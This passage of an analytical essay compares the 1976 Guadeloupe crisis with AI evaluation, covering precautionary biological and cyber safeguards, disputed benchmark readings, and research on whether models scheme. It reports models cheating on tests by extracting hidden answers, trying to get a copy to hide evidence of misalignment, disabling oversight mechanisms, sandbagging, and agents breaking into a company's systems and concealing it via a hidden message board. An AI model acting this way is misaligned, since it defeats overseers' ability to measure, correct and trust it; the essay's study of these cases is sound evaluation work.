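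In three experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested how people respond to warnings about AI. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Like the Pew survey, this is only indirect evidence about disagreement, because the experiments tested different kinds of headline rather than experts contradicting each other.

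Of the disputes Dieckmann and Johnson studied, the one over nanotechnology is the closest to AI, because both are new technologies that many people know little about. If AI is similar, people's trust in science will strongly affect how they explain a dispute between evaluators. Who employs the evaluators could matter too. Dieckmann and Johnson cite German research in which people were more likely to attribute a dispute to the scientists' motives when one worked in industry and the other at a university. People could easily explain a disagreement between an AI developer's own staff and an outside evaluator the same way, even if both sides are honest and the test result is ambiguous.

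## AI safeguards adopted on inconclusive tests, 2025 and 2026

The prefect of Guadeloupe ordered an evacuation because his advisers could not exclude a deadly eruption. Since May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have added safeguards to several new models for much the same reason. Their tests had not established whether these models could help someone cause a catastrophe.

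### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but "could not rule out the need".

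Under Anthropic's policy, that doubt was enough to require the stronger protections. According to the company's announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, a model must have them if it reaches the threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, on the specific fear of "uplifting a novice terrorist". In this field, uplift means how much a model improves on what people could do without it.

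Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the company's report on the model and its tests, describes the most direct test of uplift. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much, but every plan still contained critical failures.

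Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was narrowly inside the acceptable range. If the internet group's true average had been 22 per cent instead of 25, a difference well within the stated margin of 13 points, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule the danger out. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a ratio of 1.7 and kept the older protections.

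The trial could not have shown that Claude met either of Anthropic's criteria. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, so even if everyone using Claude had produced a perfect plan, their average would have been only 4 times as high, below the required ratio. The rise would have been 75 percentage points, short of the 80 that Anthropic set as an alternative.

The other biological tests gave mixed results.

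| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17, one fewer than the previous model |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

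Someone who expected danger could point to the first row, and someone who did not could point to the third. The second row was no longer informative because Anthropic had released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with only the older protections.

Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls "rule-out" tests. A low score shows that a model has not crossed a threshold, but a high score does not show that it has. Tests that can show a model has crossed a threshold are much harder to run and usually involve human trials, and few developers ran any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

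The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and allowed exemptions for vetted organisations. It used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model and running it without the classifiers. These included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model.

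These measures required extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and wrongly blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it could withdraw the protections if it later found them unnecessary. Anthropic also acted early to get practice with the safeguards before a model clearly needed them.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg questioned whether tests like these show that an amateur could develop a biological weapon. Anthropic partly agreed. It said trials based on written plans were much weaker evidence than real attempts would be, and it was unsure how much the need for hands-on laboratory skill holds amateurs back. The experts it surveyed generally thought such skill was important, though some thought others overstated its importance.

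### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first system that OpenAI rated "High" for biological and chemical risk. A High system can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, and called the rating precautionary.

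That wording is less informative than Anthropic's. A lack of definitive evidence could mean anything from a remote possibility to a strong case with one gap. Anthropic at least told readers that it had tried and failed to show the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers on it at all times, and sent suspicious requests to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the model was dangerous, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a round-up of reactions, includes a reply by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to sceptics who think models only provide information a web search could find.

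Outside opinion was divided. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. The reviewer ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, was less impressed and pointed out that the system performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models such as o3. If so, o3 may have needed more protection than it got, ChatGPT agent may have needed less, or a system that can act on a computer may be more dangerous than one that only answers questions, even with the same test scores.

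*ChatGPT Agent* also criticises OpenAI for not stating whether it had put in place the security controls that its own rules require for a High rating. NTI praised the rating, but a rating protects people only if the safeguards are in place. OpenAI soon gave one of its GPT-5 models the same precautionary rating, in almost the same words, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

### A trial in a real laboratory

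In February 2026, Hong and others published a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI helps novices with actual laboratory work rather than written plans. Of the participants with AI help, 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. The researchers also estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

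The first result rests on too few successes to be very reassuring. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. A standard calculation on those counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of success rates, so the data are compatible with AI seriously hindering people or nearly tripling their success rate.

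A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have a four in five chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the trial because AI help produced no measurable gain in finishing the work, the outcome that matters most. Even the gain per task might be zero, because the interval includes 1. The contrast with Anthropic's planning trial also supports their view, since it suggests that a model that greatly improves a novice's plan may do little to help carry it out in a laboratory.

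People who favour precaution can cite the estimate of 1.4, because an attacker would have to complete several steps. If AI help multiplied the chance of success at each step by 1.4, and the steps were independent, it would multiply the chance of overall success by 2.7 over three steps and by 5.4 over five. The three-step figure is close to the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, and the five-step figure is above the 5 that it considered a significant added risk. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's limits applied to scores for written plans and real steps are not independent. The trial also measured overall success directly and found no such gain, but it had too few successes to rule one out.

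The trial therefore did not settle whether the precautions of 2025 had been necessary. It also came nine months after Anthropic had to decide. It tested models from mid-2025, so it is relevant to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent but weak evidence about the more capable models that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing by the summer of 2026.

### Two thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the rare expertise that even a well-resourced team would need. Three models released that year received the same two verdicts but did not all receive the same protections.

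| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Treated as reached | Not reached | Expanded |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Treated as reached | Not reached | ASL-3, as for the earlier Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Treated as reached | Not reached | Expanded, as for Fable 5 |

Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. In the system card for both, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold.

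Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) gives a more specific reason. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the previous top model, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

Arguing from a model's particular weaknesses is better than arguing from one borderline score, because other people can see what would change the conclusion. But the argument assumes that a skilled team could not work around those weaknesses, and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and it wants third parties to run evaluations too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),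 published in August, also lists an updated threshold definition for novel weapons, so verdicts from different months may not be directly comparable.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology classifiers if Opus 5 does not. He reads the results as showing that Opus 5 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. Anthropic justified the lighter protections by judging that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. That is a weak reason, because it would also hold if the two models were equally risky. Anthropic's better argument was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. By September, Anthropic had gone back to the expanded safeguards for Opus 5.5.

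Those safeguards disrupted users' work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that at launch Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model, and that some users had sessions stop mid-task. On 6 August Anthropic announced new classifier rules that cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. It still did not let Fable 5 answer questions about dual-use work, such as some virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

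Cybersecurity users face a similar restriction. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack, but temporarily chose a wider margin of safety against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. Verified security professionals are to get broader access, and organisations whose biological research is hindered can apply for an exemption.

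### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI adopted its cyber precautions in a similar way, but a firmer conclusion came much sooner. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. By August the question was whether an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the next level.

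Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is rated Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. Doubt about a Critical rating can therefore disrupt a developer's work long before it affects customers.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. This pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, so it should not be attributed to the rating alone.

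On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so legitimate security researchers outside that group cannot use them.

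The designation supports the August decision. If OpenAI had waited for a firm answer, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under controls that were inadequate by its own framework. But OpenAI made the designation itself, and a developer that has already adopted safeguards may find it easier to conclude that they were needed. The designation is also about what Astra can do, and does not show that the safeguards prevented an attack.

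The precaution for Opus 4 has had no comparable test. In a later account of the decision, Anthropic still described it as precautionary. The absence of a biological attack would not show whether the safeguards were needed, since it could mean either that they had worked or that there had been no threat to stop. The concern about Mythos 5 a year later suggests that Anthropic was right to want practice with the classifiers, but it does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

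Tests for hacking and for biological weapons differ partly for practical reasons. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a computer network and see whether it gets in, but they can't ask novices to build a biological weapon. They have to rely on written plans and safer laboratory tasks instead, and then argue about how closely those resemble building a weapon.

### How much doubt is enough

The case for acting on inconclusive evidence is strongest when safeguards are cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost 50 million dollars a year and would prevent an attack causing 100 billion dollars of damage. By the break-even rule used earlier for Guadeloupe, they are worthwhile if the annual chance of such an attack is above 1 in 2,000. If they would stop only half of such attacks, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A trial with ten people in each group cannot rule out probabilities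 that low, so waiting for proof of danger would be a mistake.

"Cannot rule out" is a poor standard by itself because no test can reduce the probability of a catastrophe to zero, so the phrase could apply to almost any capable model. Outsiders also need to know how likely the developer thinks the danger is and what drawbacks the precaution has. Anthropic came closest to providing this in 2025, when it published the ratio it considered acceptable, but it then adopted safeguards after a result below that ratio. Its reason, that the result was too close to the limit, is sensible for such a small trial. It would have been clearer to set a lower limit and explain the margin for error.

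Developers have not applied the standard consistently either. Anthropic treated a threshold as reached for Opus 4 because it could not rule it out. For Mythos 5, it found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than before, yet did not treat that threshold as reached. It strengthened the biological safeguards on Fable 5, so the public may have been no worse protected. But Anthropic was unsure about both thresholds and acted as though only one had been reached, so its stated rule does not fully explain its decisions.

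A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was confused by a related distinction between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users get the same safeguards either way, but the developer can remove provisional safeguards without having to withdraw a finding of danger.

These safeguards may be difficult to remove. Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to the older protections, but in July 2026 it was still applying ASL-3 to Opus 5. New models are usually more capable, and tests that once separated safe models from doubtful ones can't do so when every model passes them. A developer that cannot rule out a danger in one model will rarely be able to rule it out in the next, unless the tests improve faster than the models.

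## AI test results that evaluators read differently

In 1976 Los Alamos corrected the false reports of fresh glass by examining the ash again. Examining the evidence again doesn't help when everyone already accepts what a test recorded. People may still disagree about a fact the test did not settle, such as what a model would have done under other conditions. They may also disagree about a definition, such as what counts as solving a task, or about what anyone should do about the result. Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 involve these disagreements in different proportions.

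### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, often reports a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model runs. METR estimates the time horizon by giving the model software tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve to its successes and failures, and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

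In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

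METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval is more than five years.

The scoring rule matters so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In an invented example, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 65 per cent of four-hour tasks and 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the last figure to 65 per cent, the horizon rises to roughly 100 hours, and raising it to 70 per cent gives more than 500. The flatter curve crosses 50 per cent far beyond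 the longest task, where there are no data.

None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success probably overstates Sol's ability, since real work seldom comes with a hidden answer. Excluding the cheating attempts would be fair if they were like the rest, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The intervals show only how uncertain the estimate is under a given rule, and 71 hours is well outside the interval for METR's standard rule.

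METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below even the company's High threshold.

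So METR and OpenAI did not disagree about the consequence, and the competing readings were all METR's own. The readings differ mainly in how they define success. It is also unknown how well Sol would have done without cheating, though METR could find out more by closing the loopholes and repeating the tests. Until then, the choice of definition affects how Sol ranks against its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

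METR reported the problem openly, and the press covered it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and called the performance figures barely usable. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the teams were checking for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

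### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

A model plays through a harness, the software that passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that this harness held its models back. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and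 dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises older material instead of cutting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while using about a sixth of the output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. It argued that these settings better reflect real use because its models train and run with them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

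When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published results for its Standard harness and for a "Provider Adapter" with the features OpenAI wanted. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers games that are not public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
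| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning affected results a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, though, Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It disclosed the different harness in a footnote and said that the two settings did not specifically target the benchmark. But its table put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness, which made Astra's score look about 13 times as high. Astra's score was 8 times as high when both models used the Standard harness, and less than 3 times as high when both used OpenAI's preferred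 settings, though that last comparison mixes two sets of games.

At a press briefing the day before the launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize called Astra a major step forward but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

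ARC Prize did credit Astra with human parity in one respect, the number of actions it used. With the adapter, it used fewer than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than a typical player's performance. OpenAI's launch post quoted an ARC Prize representative on this result, and the quotation does not mention the adapter.

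Press reports presented the scores differently. Buntz's launch-day article, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), put the lower figure first. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, gave both. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported human parity and stressed that the benchmark was independent, but did not mention the harness.

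The Next Web later admitted, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that its launch coverage had compared 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent without the caveat. The headline overcorrects, because Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games with the same two settings, so Astra itself must account for much of the difference.

Other harnesses may make an even bigger difference. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its product and 30.16 per cent without it. If the claim is correct, a near-perfect score is not unique to Astra and is little help in choosing between models.

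Evaluators accept both scores, since ARC Prize obtained them itself, but disagree about whether "the model" includes the software its maker supplies. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter better shows what OpenAI's customers can get. The higher score matters more for assessing danger, because a malicious user can pick the best harness available. The argument over AGI is also about a definition, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in a generous one.

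ARC Prize published the score and cost of every run in the table, but OpenAI was less open. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent. That matches the adapter score at maximum effort, so OpenAI probably replaced it with the best result at any effort, the rule stated at the bottom of its post. The rule is legitimate, but readers need to know that 99.9 per cent was the highest of six runs.

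Forlini also found that OpenAI changed other scores after publishing the post, and later changed some of them back. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that OpenAI had not even stated how many questions the hallucination test contained. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal, but wanted companies to explain what they had changed.

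### Whether models scheme

Some researchers believe that tests have caught AI models scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with what their developers or users want. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published one of the most cited studies. Apollo gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then came across information that their developers wanted something different, along with a way to disable an oversight mechanism, and some of them disabled it.

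Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that such evidence is too weak to show whether current models scheme. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so the criticism came from inside the field. They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs and that Nim often just kept signing until he got what he wanted.

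Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes:** People often repeat a story in which GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual help, to get past a test meant to block bots. They rarely add that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls:** In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did so. This does not rule out the duller explanation that models follow instructions.
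- **Unclear theory:** Researchers have not agreed on what would count as evidence. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting down, people call it resistance. If it wavered between recommending two desserts, nobody would worry.
- **Loaded language:** One study repeatedly describes a model as "pretending", although a system that can play any role may have no fixed identity from which to pretend.

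The TaskRabbit story shows how hard it is to correct an anecdote. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes a prompt that told GPT-4 to hire a person on TaskRabbit and mentions that it already had a user account. OpenAI's published description left this out. But the essay also misdescribed the researchers' role at first, and the magazine printed a correction.

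Researchers can answer parts of the critique, because only some claims require a control group. If a developer says its model always obeys a rule, one clear violation disproves this, however contrived the situation. Similarly, one successful plan can show that a model is capable of something, provided the plan is too elaborate to be luck. Controls are essential for claims about how often a model would misbehave of its own accord, because researchers can produce almost any rate by changing the instructions.

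The objection to loaded language is weaker. Deception is hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes, and the alternative wording would often be harder to understand. Even if a model is only playing the part of an assistant, its behaviour matters because that part is what most users deal with. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical about scheming, told Quanta Magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

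Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, gave the magazine a more theoretical reply, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent system will see that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it, even if nobody tells it to survive. Mitchell answers that people do not behave this way, since someone sent to fetch a coffee does not start gathering resources to make sure nobody can stop them. Her example shows that the tendency is not inevitable, but only tests can establish whether AI models have it.

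A different reply is that the stakes are high enough to accept weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because it invites bias, and they are right to judge the evidence separately from the stakes. A break-even calculation already includes the size of the possible loss, so raising the estimated probability as well would count the stakes twice.

### Newer evidence of scheming

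Two months after the critique, Apollo and OpenAI published a study that met several of its demands. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they found "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against deception, and tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

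The study reported rates instead of anecdotes and compared models before and after training. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Since the training also made the models more aware of being tested, part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. On conversations representative of everyday ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, though OpenAI used a different method there, so this reduction is not directly comparable to the one in covert actions.

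OpenAI acknowledges that a fall in covert actions could also mean that a model has learned to hide them better. The study therefore shows that the training changed the models' behaviour, but not why. OpenAI had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming, but it did see early signs of the problem in all frontier models. The critics would not accept that second claim from such tests.

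Some evidence available by 2026 did not depend on fictional shutdown scenarios. METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks and noted that it concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The Next Web reported that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done.

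These cases make it harder to explain everything as role-play, but they do not show that the models had aims of their own. Sol's cheating raised its test score, much as Nim's signing got him food, and the agents at Hugging Face may have taken an assigned task too far. The Next Web contrasts those agents with Anthropic's models, which reached three organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation and did not recognise that some of the machines were real. The break-ins look similar from outside, but the OpenAI case is more worrying because there is evidence of concealment.

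METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect and report such problems. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported such a fall with Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But when OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

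A reader inclined to trust OpenAI can conclude that it trained Astra better, while a more suspicious reader can conclude that Astra hides more. OpenAI says Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, which is some evidence for the first conclusion. But the test and monitoring results both come from OpenAI, so an outside evaluator would need access to the reasoning to check them.

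*SchemeArena*, published in September 2026, tests separately whether models scheme on their own and whether they can scheme when given guidance. Summerfield and colleagues had asked researchers to test this distinction between propensity and capability. The paper also examines whether reasoning about scheming leads to action, and whether awareness of monitoring suppresses it. The results are of limited use for judging current models, because the models it lists, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in spring 2025 or earlier. Another AI model simulates the tools that the tested models use, so the tests may not closely resemble real work.

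The dispute over scheming is partly factual, because nobody has established how often models act covertly when no one has designed a situation to encourage it. It is also about what counts as scheming. A model that hides an unfinished task has taken a covert action by OpenAI's measure, but few people would call that a secret agenda. Summerfield and colleagues, Apollo and OpenAI all take the risk seriously and want better tests, but Summerfield and colleagues object to describing current models as schemers on the present evidence.

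Openness has been uneven. Summerfield and colleagues praise the field for releasing data and code, but as far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had yet passed formal peer review. For the 2025 study, OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. It also published sample transcripts, but readers without Apollo's access cannot check how typical those samples are.

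## Which lessons of 1976 carry over to AI evaluation

No published work seems to compare the Guadeloupe crisis with AI evaluation, so nobody has yet had a chance to criticise the comparison that follows. Until recently, AI evaluation also offered little to compare. Since October 2025 METR has written reviews of some of Anthropic's judgements of danger, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work more closely with their staff and internal systems.

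### A second laboratory

The false report of fresh glass came two days before the evacuation order, and Los Alamos corrected it five weeks later. The earthquakes were increasing, so the prefect could hardly have waited that long, but his advisers could have treated the result as provisional until a second laboratory had checked it.

AI evaluators should find repetition easier, because every copy of a model is identical. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published results of tests they had run on each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. But each company used its own tests, so neither repeated the other's measurements. Customers were also already using the models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests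 in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests, but it shows how easily a check that depends on a competitor can end.

The nearest AI equivalent to the Los Alamos correction came from a question METR asked Anthropic about training. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model directly on the content of its written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for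 details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR did not make that measurement itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a year later, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it still worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. That is closer to what the Paris panel did in November 1976 than to examining the ash again.

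### What the probability refers to

In August 1976 Tomblin gave a probability for a large eruption and the prefect gave one for "nothing", so nobody could compare the two figures. AI developers often give no number. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed that it was low, but two people can both call a risk low when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million.

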